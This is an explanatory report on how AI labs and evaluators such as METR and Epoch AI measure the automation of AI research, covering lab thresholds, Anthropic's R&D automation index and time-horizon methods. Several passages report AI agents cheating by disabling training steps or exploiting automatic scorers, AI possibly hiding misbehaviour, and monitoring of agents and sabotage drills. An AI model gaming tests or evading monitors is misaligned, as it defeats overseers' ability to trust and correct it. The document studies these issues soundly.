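The group later adopted an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. In the 2025 version, this is an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The main added requirement is judgement, because the AI must choose the experiments as well as write the code for them. The AI Futures Project publishes forecast dates for these milestones and has not declared that any AI has reached them.

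### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It based this claim on its own measurements.

One of those measurements is how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI-based classifier to judge the outcomes and sort the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

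An intervention might be a one-line hint or a complete change of plan, and OpenAI doesn't say which was more common. Human interns need help too, so these figures are compatible with a definition that includes human direction. The figures are weaker evidence about tasks that take a few days, since even an eight-hour task takes only one working day.

The success rates may also overstate the agents' ability, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed some of the more open-ended research. But as researchers come to trust the agents more, they will give them harder work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

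OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, five agents that each spend a workday failing at the same problem would add five workdays to the total.

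The definition has no cost condition. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but these amounts are large enough that a comparison with an intern's salary would probably matter.

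There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI built what it originally promised. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the September goal as an "autonomous" AI research intern. In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote "under human direction" instead. FutureSearch gave only a 43% probability that the announcement would satisfy a milestone requiring an autonomous system. OpenAI seems to have met the definition it published in September, though its evidence for the longest tasks is thin. That definition also seems weaker than the word "autonomous" implied.

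According to OpenAI, people still choose what to research and which results to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying its systems. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. So the intern carries out some of the research but directs very little of it.

OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This system would advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), still under human supervision, and its results would help improve later versions of it. Heaven reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that can work indefinitely and coherently, as people do. Such a system, unlike an intern who completes a task and waits for the next one, would have to keep a line of research going for months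 and recognize when it was no longer worthwhile.

The September announcement gives no price, speed or number of copies for the automated researcher, and no test for deciding when OpenAI has built one. The company therefore has a lot of freedom to decide in 2028 what counts as an automated researcher.

OpenAI also doesn't say in its announcement where the intern stands on the Preparedness Framework's self-improvement levels, and it mentions the framework only in connection with cyber capabilities. This omission is strange, because a system that does several days of research work for most of the staff sounds fairly close to the assistant that the High level describes. The intern may still be below that level if a mid-career engineer needs much less correction than the agents do. The Critical level looks further off, since OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive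 self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Reference worker | Duties | Cost | Supervision | Judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI R&D | None; compares rates of progress | AI progress as a whole | Not specified | Not specified | Anthropic | Not declared reached |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | None; compares rates of progress | AI development as a whole | Not specified | Not specified | Google | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
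| Google: automation level 1 | Any Google team improving AI capabilities | All of the team's work | About equal, all-inclusive | None | Google | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI: High (2025 text) | Mid-career research engineer | Assisting every researcher | Not specified | By the researcher | OpenAI | Not addressed in the intern announcement |
| OpenAI: Critical (2025 text) | Human research scientists, or the pace of 2024 | All AI R&D | Not specified | None, if reached by replacement | OpenAI | OpenAI describes full self-improvement as still ahead |
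| OpenAI: research intern | Skilled researcher with a few days | Well-defined tasks | Not specified | Human direction | OpenAI | Declared reached, September 2026 |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Not specified | Advancing deep learning and alignment | Not specified | Human supervision | OpenAI | Goal for March 2028 |
| AI Futures: superhuman coder | Company's best engineer | Coding for AI research | 5% of computing power runs 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed | None | Forecasters | Forecast |
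| AI Futures: automated coder | Entire coding staff | All coding | No stated figure | None | Forecasters | Forecast |
| AI Futures: superhuman AI researcher | Best human AI researcher | All AI research | Cheap enough for many copies, and faster | None | Forecasters | Forecast |

Only Google's automation level is based on whether AI can do the same work as people for about the same money, the comparison an ordinary employer would make. The AI Futures Project's 2025 milestones require AI to be much cheaper than people for the work it does, and most of the developers' other thresholds don't mention cost.

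### Meeting one threshold and failing another

Suppose Google built an AI that could do the work of all its research teams at the same speed and cost. Google would then reach the automation level. If it replaced all its researchers with this AI and changed nothing else, progress would continue at the same pace, so Google would not reach the acceleration level or satisfy Anthropic's condition.

Google would probably run more copies of the AI. But if each copy costs about as much as a human researcher, Google could already get much of that extra effort by hiring, provided it could find the people. Research would speed up greatly only if the AI became cheaper, thought faster, or relieved a shortage of good researchers.

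A company could also satisfy Anthropic's condition while still needing human researchers. For example, a typical research project might take 100 days: 60 for writing code, 20 for deciding what to try, and 20 for waiting while experiments run. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and did nothing else, the project would take 6 + 20 + 20 = 46 days, so research would go about 2.2 times as fast. If all of the company's projects sped up like this, and its capabilities improved in proportion, it would satisfy the condition. But people would still make every decision about what to try, so taking them away, as in the removal test, would stop the research.

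This AI would not meet Google's automation level and could not be a superhuman AI researcher. It would also fail OpenAI's speed condition for Critical, because even instant coding would leave 40 days of deciding and waiting, making the project only two and a half times as fast. It might well pass as an automated coder if it could do all of the coding without help.

These cases create different problems for the people responsible for safety. If research progresses twice as fast while people still direct it, they understand what is happening but have half the time to respond. If AI replaces the staff while progress stays at its old pace, there is plenty of time to respond, but perhaps nobody left who knows the work well enough to notice a mistake. Chan, Padarath and colleagues similarly note that people who stop doing hands-on research could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.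 A company that tracked only one kind of threshold could miss the other problem.

### Who decides that a threshold has been reached

Each developer judges its own models, which is defensible because the best evidence about AI R&D is inside the companies. When Google tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack, it has to allow for attackers who would put more effort into using the model than its testers did. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI R&D than it does, so it treats its own experience of speeding up research as evidence.

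But the companies also have an interest in the answer. If Google declared that a model had reached the automation level, its own recommendation would be to adopt exceptional security, which might slow its research. When OpenAI declared that it had built an intern, it showed that it had met its own deadline. So we should expect developers to be a little slow to announce that they have crossed a danger threshold and a little quick to announce that they have reached a goal. This doesn't mean any of the published judgements is wrong.

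The judgements also depend less and less on fixed tests. Google calls its assessment of R&D automation "holistic", meaning it considers many kinds of evidence together. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, observes the same trend at all three companies. He thinks the approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. He also thinks the practical decisions so far have seemed reasonable. However, an outsider can't easily tell which kind of company is making the assessment.

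Outside evaluators have had less chance to check for dangers from automated AI R&D than for other dangers. Google's report on Argon has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but none for AI R&D. Anthropic has gone somewhat further. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request external reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 judgement showed that external checks can be useful, because it revealed how much the judgement depended on the answers of 16 employees. But METR reviewed evidence that Anthropic had gathered and did not run its own trial inside the company.

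OpenAI described its methods alongside its figures for the intern, so outsiders can criticise them but can't check the classifier's labels without seeing the tasks. OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary. They cover most but not all use of its coding agents, and "researcher" includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Outsiders could check on companies without trade secrets being published. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Companies could report how they divide computing power between uses and what share of their research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Outside groups can already estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. These figures would make it harder for a company to automate most of its research without outsiders noticing, though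 they would not show whether AI could replace a researcher.

Timing is another weakness. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but by then its own staff may have been using the model for research for some time. Google also monitors models during development and requires a review before internal uses it considers high-risk. Its framework allows it to skip the full assessment for low-risk external releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers.

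*Hindustan Times' Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October 2026, two weeks after making Argon widely available, and offered it first to a select group of cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that its researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still had no entry for Carbon, so the latest published finding on Google's two R&D levels was for Argon.

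## Rating how much of research work AI does

A threshold such as Google's automation level is either met or not, so AI could take over much of a laboratory's work before it is met. Epoch AI and Anthropic have tried to measure partial automation by dividing AI R&D into tasks or pieces of work, rating AI's share of each, and reporting how much of the work has reached a given level of automation.

### From a job to a list of tasks

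O\*NET, the database that economists use, covers the whole American economy, so its descriptions are broad. The occupation closest to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its fifteen tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Almost everything an AI researcher does fits that description, so rating how much of that task AI does would provide little information.

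In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of tasks in AI R&D alone, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled from earlier research and brainstorming. Its six categories cover different parts of the research cycle. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring experiments, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping finished models available to users. Each of these areas is divided into individual tasks.

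The three researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. They tried to divide work that needs research taste (a sense of what is worth trying) especially finely, because people disagree about it. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, which refines a model after its main training. So the number of tasks in a category partly reflects how unevenly the researchers expect AI to automate it, and may have little to do with how many hours people spend on it.

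They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. The table illustrates the six levels with invented examples of monitoring a training run.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | None | An engineer watches the charts herself |
| 1: marginal | Occasional help that doesn't change how she works | She asks AI what an error message means |
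| 2: assists | Speeds up parts, while she mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the errors, and she checks it |
| 3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | AI searches the logs where she tells it to, and she chooses the remedy |
| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | She asks AI to keep the run healthy overnight and approves its repairs |
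| 5: autonomous | Works from end to end with little or no human involvement | AI watches the run and repairs it, and nobody checks |

The scale combines how much of the work AI does with how closely people supervise it. A company could therefore move a task from 4 to 5 without any improvement in the AI if it stopped reviewing the AI's work, and move it back to 4 by resuming reviews after an accident.

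An average of the ratings would hide important differences. A laboratory with ten tasks at level 4 has the same average as one with five tasks at level 3 and five at level 5. People in the first laboratory supervise every task, while those in the second work closely on half of the tasks and hardly need to think about the rest.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic applied Epoch's scale to its own research and published the results on September 17, 2026, as a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages. It used its own Claude models to make the ratings.

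In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. To reach that level, it would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, including the 26% that Claude leads. So more than 64% of the work was at level 3, where people still direct AI closely, and less than 10% was below that level.

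The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may look so abrupt partly because of the way the index counts. If a quarter of the work fell just short of level 4 in February because people had to correct Claude slightly too often, a modest improvement would have moved all of it up to level 4. The rise is good evidence that Claude needs less direction than before, but weaker evidence of how quickly its abilities improved.

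The finding that Claude isn't yet autonomous has some outside support. METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

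Anthropic plans to update its metrics regularly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a November 5 statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of the company's AI progress.

Even a score of 100% at level 4 wouldn't show that Anthropic could pass the removal test, because people would still make each high-level request and approve the result.

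### Counting code and successful sessions

Companies also publish simpler figures, most often the share of their code that AI writes. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic says that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The gap between the companies may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic measures merged code and Alphabet measures generated code.

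Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but led only 26% of its AI R&D work in August. These figures are compatible because an engineer can direct AI closely while it writes every line, which would put the work at level 3, and because AI R&D includes much besides code.

Code share can mislead even about coding. Imagine a team that writes 100 lines a day without AI. AI then adds 400 lines a day of tests and small tools that nobody had time to write before. AI now writes 80% of the code, but it hasn't taken over any of the team's old work, because the team still writes the same 100 lines.

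Writing more code also creates more to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how speeding up only one part of a process limits the gain to the whole.

Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks people gave it in May 2026, about 50 percentage points more than six months before, according to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This success rate doesn't measure how much of the work AI does. If staff gave Claude only a tenth of their hardest tasks, it would complete less than 8% of the total at that rate.

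### What the percentage measures

The percentage of work that AI does also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a researcher's job consists of ten tasks and AI now leads six of them. Before AI, those six took 12 hours of her 40-hour week. AI's score is then 60% if every task counts equally, but 30% if tasks are weighted by the hours they used to take.

The score changes again once she adjusts to the AI. Suppose supervising it takes two hours a week, and she spends the ten hours she has saved on the four remaining tasks. Those four then fill 38 of her 40 hours, so the tasks that AI leads account for only 5% of her time. If she stopped supervising the AI, a score based on her current hours would fall to zero, even though AI had taken over those tasks completely.

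The score could also rise without AI gaining any new ability. Because AI does the six tasks cheaply, the researcher might ask for ten times as much of that work. A person would need 120 hours a week to do it all. With her own 38 hours, the total is 158 hours of work, of which AI does 76%.

| Way of counting | AI's score |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI leads, out of ten | 60% |
| Share of the researcher's old hours | 30% |
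| Share of her present hours | 5% |
| Share of the hours people would need for all the work now done | 76% |

The AI is the same in every row, and so are the four tasks the researcher still has to do. She has 38 hours for them instead of 28, so she gets through about 36% more of them. That gain may matter more to her employer than any of the four scores.

Her old hours are probably the best weights for following a trend, because they don't change when she reorganises her week. But they go out of date, as the basket of goods in a price index does when shoppers change what they buy. A company could publish scores with both old and new weights, which would show how far people had moved to other work. Without knowing the weights, we can't tell whether AI does more of the work at a company that scores 26% or at one that scores 40%.

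The two hours of supervision in the example may be too low. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half of the working week.

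If supervising the AI took the researcher in the example 12 hours, the AI would still lead six tasks out of ten, but she would have no more time for the other four than before.

### How far to trust the ratings

Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. The hardest distinction is probably between levels 3 and 4. Suppose an engineer gives AI a one-paragraph request and then corrects it five times. One rater might call this close direction and another ordinary supervision. If a fifth of a company's work is like this, two careful raters could differ by 20 percentage points on the share that AI "leads".

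Still, a rating of who did what is better evidence than a general impression of how much AI helps, because a second person can at least check the rating against the same records. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

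Using Claude as the rater adds further problems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Claude might give AI too much credit. The records could also mislead it, because an agent logs everything it does in detail, while a researcher may decide to drop an experiment during a conversation that nobody writes down.

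A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. But if a company changed the rating model between two readings, part of any rise might come from the new model. The company could avoid this by having one model rate both periods, and by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. These checks would take little work compared with the research the index describes.

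The list of tasks is also incomplete. Epoch AI calls it a first attempt and invites researchers to point out tasks it missed. Some of the missing work may be coordination between tasks. If AI led all sixty or so tasks, somebody might still have to request each one, put them in a sensible order and notice when two results conflict. Unless the list includes this work, a rating of "leads" on every task would make the laboratory look more automated than it is.

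A list based on human research could also make AI look less capable than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research, in which case such a list would miss what mattered. For example, if AI made up for poor choices by running thousands of cheap experiments, its rating for "choosing experiments" would stay near zero even though research no longer depended on that skill.

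For similar reasons, forecasters can't predict when AI will replace researchers just by extending the index's trend to 100%. They would first need to know which tasks progress depends on. The list is more useful for interpreting other evidence. When AI's score on a coding benchmark rises, for instance, a forecaster can check which of the sixty tasks the benchmark covers.

### Fourteen other measures

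Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for AI R&D automation, including a few discussed earlier as evidence about replacing staff. They think benchmarks are a poor guide to how much AI helps in real workplaces. They also argue that we need to know the effects of automation as well as its extent. For example, automation might speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

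Their other main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing work faster than people can review it, or narrow it by helping with the review.

| Metric | What a company could learn |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI R&D tests | What AI might soon be able to do |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
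| Drills with an AI under orders to sabotage research | How much sabotage its safeguards would catch |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | How closely it needs to watch its AI |
| Yearly fall in computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast AI is improving |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as others |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences what to research, train or release |
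| Researchers' time, from tracking software | How much of the week goes on checking AI |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How many errors get past reviewers |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people, and who is left to check it |
| Computing power by activity | Whether more of it goes to running AI inside the company |
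| Computing power as a share of R&D spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much it trusts AI to do alone |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that these metrics work best in combination. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, they would be much more worried than if only one of these happened. Combining metrics also helps to rule out other explanations. For example, a company might spend a larger share of its money on computing power just because it trained a larger model. If it was instead using more AI to do its research, the breakdown of computing power by activity would show more going to running models internally.

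Anthropic's October workforce study shows why headcount needs this kind of support. Between January 2025 and June 2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires, as one would expect if AI were replacing junior researchers. But the number of technical staff kept growing. The study can't establish that AI caused the change in hiring, because the company was also expanding quickly and changing its structure.

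Some metrics are much harder to collect than others. Counting researchers or calculating the share of spending that goes to computing power is fairly easy, while tracing defects back to AI's work takes far more effort. Companies may also prefer not to publish some results. If teams of humans and AI did far better than AI alone, the result could undermine the marketing of AI agents. If AI did better alone, the public might worry about unemployment or about losing control of AI.

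Alongside its index, Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all its AI R&D and about 12% of the computing power for the part that AI drives. On this measure, AI-driven research was no more focused on capabilities than the rest. Anthropic calls the figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

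Its figures on monitoring show that people do little of the checking themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, went to a person. The sabotage drills that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose would show whether the transcripts that need human review were reaching a person.

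## Comparing AI systems with researchers on set tasks

Ratings like Anthropic's depend on someone's judgement of who did the work. A more direct method is to give researchers and AI systems the same task and score both the same way. The researchers' score is the human baseline, and an AI's score is hard to interpret without one. An AI that solves 60% of a set of problems might be far ahead of or far behind experts given the same amount of time.

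### Setting up a fair comparison

The AI and the researchers should get the same instructions and materials and be scored by the same rule. Giving them equally good tools is harder. A person uses a keyboard and a screen, while an AI needs a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that scores can depend on the scaffold and on how the tester sets up the task, so a low score may be partly due to the tester's choices.

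*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR revised its best-known test, changing the tasks and the evaluation software together. METR then produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some old models would have needed significant changes to their scaffolds. The new estimates generally fell within the margins of error of the old ones, so the revision probably made little difference.

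The choice of which people to time can matter even when all of them are skilled. An expert who has never seen a company's code might take eight hours to find a bug that the code's usual maintainer would find in one. If the tester times the newcomer, an AI that finds the bug gets credit for eight hours of work instead of one.

The AI's training data may also include the problem, because testers often take problems from public websites or published papers, where companies also collect training data. If so, the AI may recall a solution that people have to work out.

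Finally, the tester must decide how much time or money each side gets. This choice can determine who wins.

### When people overtake AI

On METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents beat experts when both had little time but lost when both had much more. Those agents are now two years old, but METR has seen the same pattern in other tests. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents often solve simple, low-budget tasks faster than people do, but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. One likely reason is that agents try the obvious ideas quickly and then have few left, while people spend the first hours learning about the problem and benefit later.

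In 2026 METR turned this pattern into a measurement called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers human labour, running the AI and computing power for experiments, so the measurement comes close to the equal-cost test for automating R&D.

METR estimated the human effort behind progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent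 most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

The AI agents started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's estimated price, people with $3,300 would gain about 1.3%, so the best agent roughly matched them at that budget. With $10,000, people would gain about 4%, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR checked more carefully and found that their gains were random noise.

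The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas. He called one of GPT-5.5's ideas the "coolest one", but most of the rest were small adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by turning off parts of the training just before the end.

The human cost figures in this comparison are weak because METR estimated them instead of timing people doing the work. The 16-hour figure may also average in early improvements that were easier to find than any left after 78 records. If late improvements cost people $5,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's gain would be worth $7,500 of human work, and its expenditure horizon could be more than twice as high as the best METR found. METR also tested none of the models released since, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. So the study is better evidence that the budget matters than of how today's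 agents compare with people.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic runs a similar test from an easier starting point every time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would take four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

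Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't estimate how much faster real training would become. The result therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview is thirteen times as good a researcher. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. The comparison with people covers only one working day, and a researcher with a month might get well past a fourfold speedup.

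The task in both tests is to make training code faster, but AI is far ahead of people on Anthropic's test and behind them on the NanoGPT one. The models were different, but the starting code probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic's code could be sped up at least 52-fold, while volunteers had already been improving the NanoGPT code for almost two years. AI companies have both kinds of code. A quick script for a new experiment may be easy to speed up, but a company has probably already tuned the code for its most expensive training runs.

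AI has also improved quickly at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results using the paper's data and code. Anthropic reports that AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later.

Agents have done less well at hard debugging, as GPT-6's failures on OpenAI's research debugging tasks suggest. This may be partly because debugging gives them less useful feedback. An agent trying to make code faster can measure whether each attempt helped, but wrong guesses about the cause of a strange result may all fail in the same way, leaving the agent with little idea of what to try next.

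### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon summarises an AI's results on many tasks as one length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. This resembles Richard Ngo's t-AGI scale, but the AI only has to complete the tasks, not beat experts at them.

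METR first timed people with relevant expertise. In the original study, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success, and an attempt counted as a failure if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives an unusually slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

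The AI systems then attempted the same tasks with no time limit. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 0.5), and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/b).

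According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points imply a b of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a person | Implied chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
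| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A model with a horizon of almost five hours may still fail one in five tasks that take a person half an hour. The curve is least reliable at its ends. For example, it implies that Opus 4.5 reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds, an estimate that isn't credible without tests on very short tasks.

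METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI can keep working. The two are easy to confuse, as when Anthropic writes that METR found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. The AI might take twenty minutes or three days to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

The success rate an agent needs depends on how hard its results are to check. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful if a researcher can see at once whether a result is right, but even 80% may be too low if she has to redo the work to find out. Repeated attempts help only if success is partly a matter of luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task will succeed at least once in four tries about 94% of the time, but an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others gains nothing from trying again.

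### Problems with the human times

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, mainly because this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, according to its 2025 summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR suggests that agents struggle more with carrying out a sequence of actions than with individual steps, which would explain why longer tasks are harder for them.

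The prediction works less well for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for forecasters who extend the trend, because some of the past growth in horizons may have been fast only because it covered this easier range.

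Counting only the people who succeed also shortens the measured task times, which makes AI look worse than it is. Suppose four experts attempt a task. Two finish, in three hours and five hours, and the other two are still working when their eight hours run out. The task's official length is √(3 × 5), or about 3.9 hours. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks like this does as well as the experts did, but its horizon is only about 3.9 hours.

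In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. If experts in general would take half as long as those people did, every time horizon should be half as long. The doubling time would stay the same, but a forecast of when AI can do a month's work would be too early.

Cheating can change a horizon as much as a new model does. Imagine that an AI passes 60% of eight-hour tasks, but gets a third of those passes by exploiting the automatic scorer. METR or any other tester could treat the dishonest runs in three ways:

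| Treatment of dishonest runs | Success rate at eight hours | 50% horizon, if the curve is as steep as Opus 4.5's |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | About 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | About 4 hours |

When judging whether an AI can replace a researcher, it seems best to count runs in which the AI was dishonest as failures, because an employer would not get the work. Leaving these runs out assumes that an honest AI would have done as well on them as it did on the rest.

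### Recent horizons

emptysqua.re gives the early values as two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3. By the spring of 2026 the estimates had become very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which at one doubling every four months is more than a year of progress.

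The range is wide because METR had few tasks that long. To find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to half, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the AI fails. It therefore reported only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. Those tasks could not reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 30-hour horizon.

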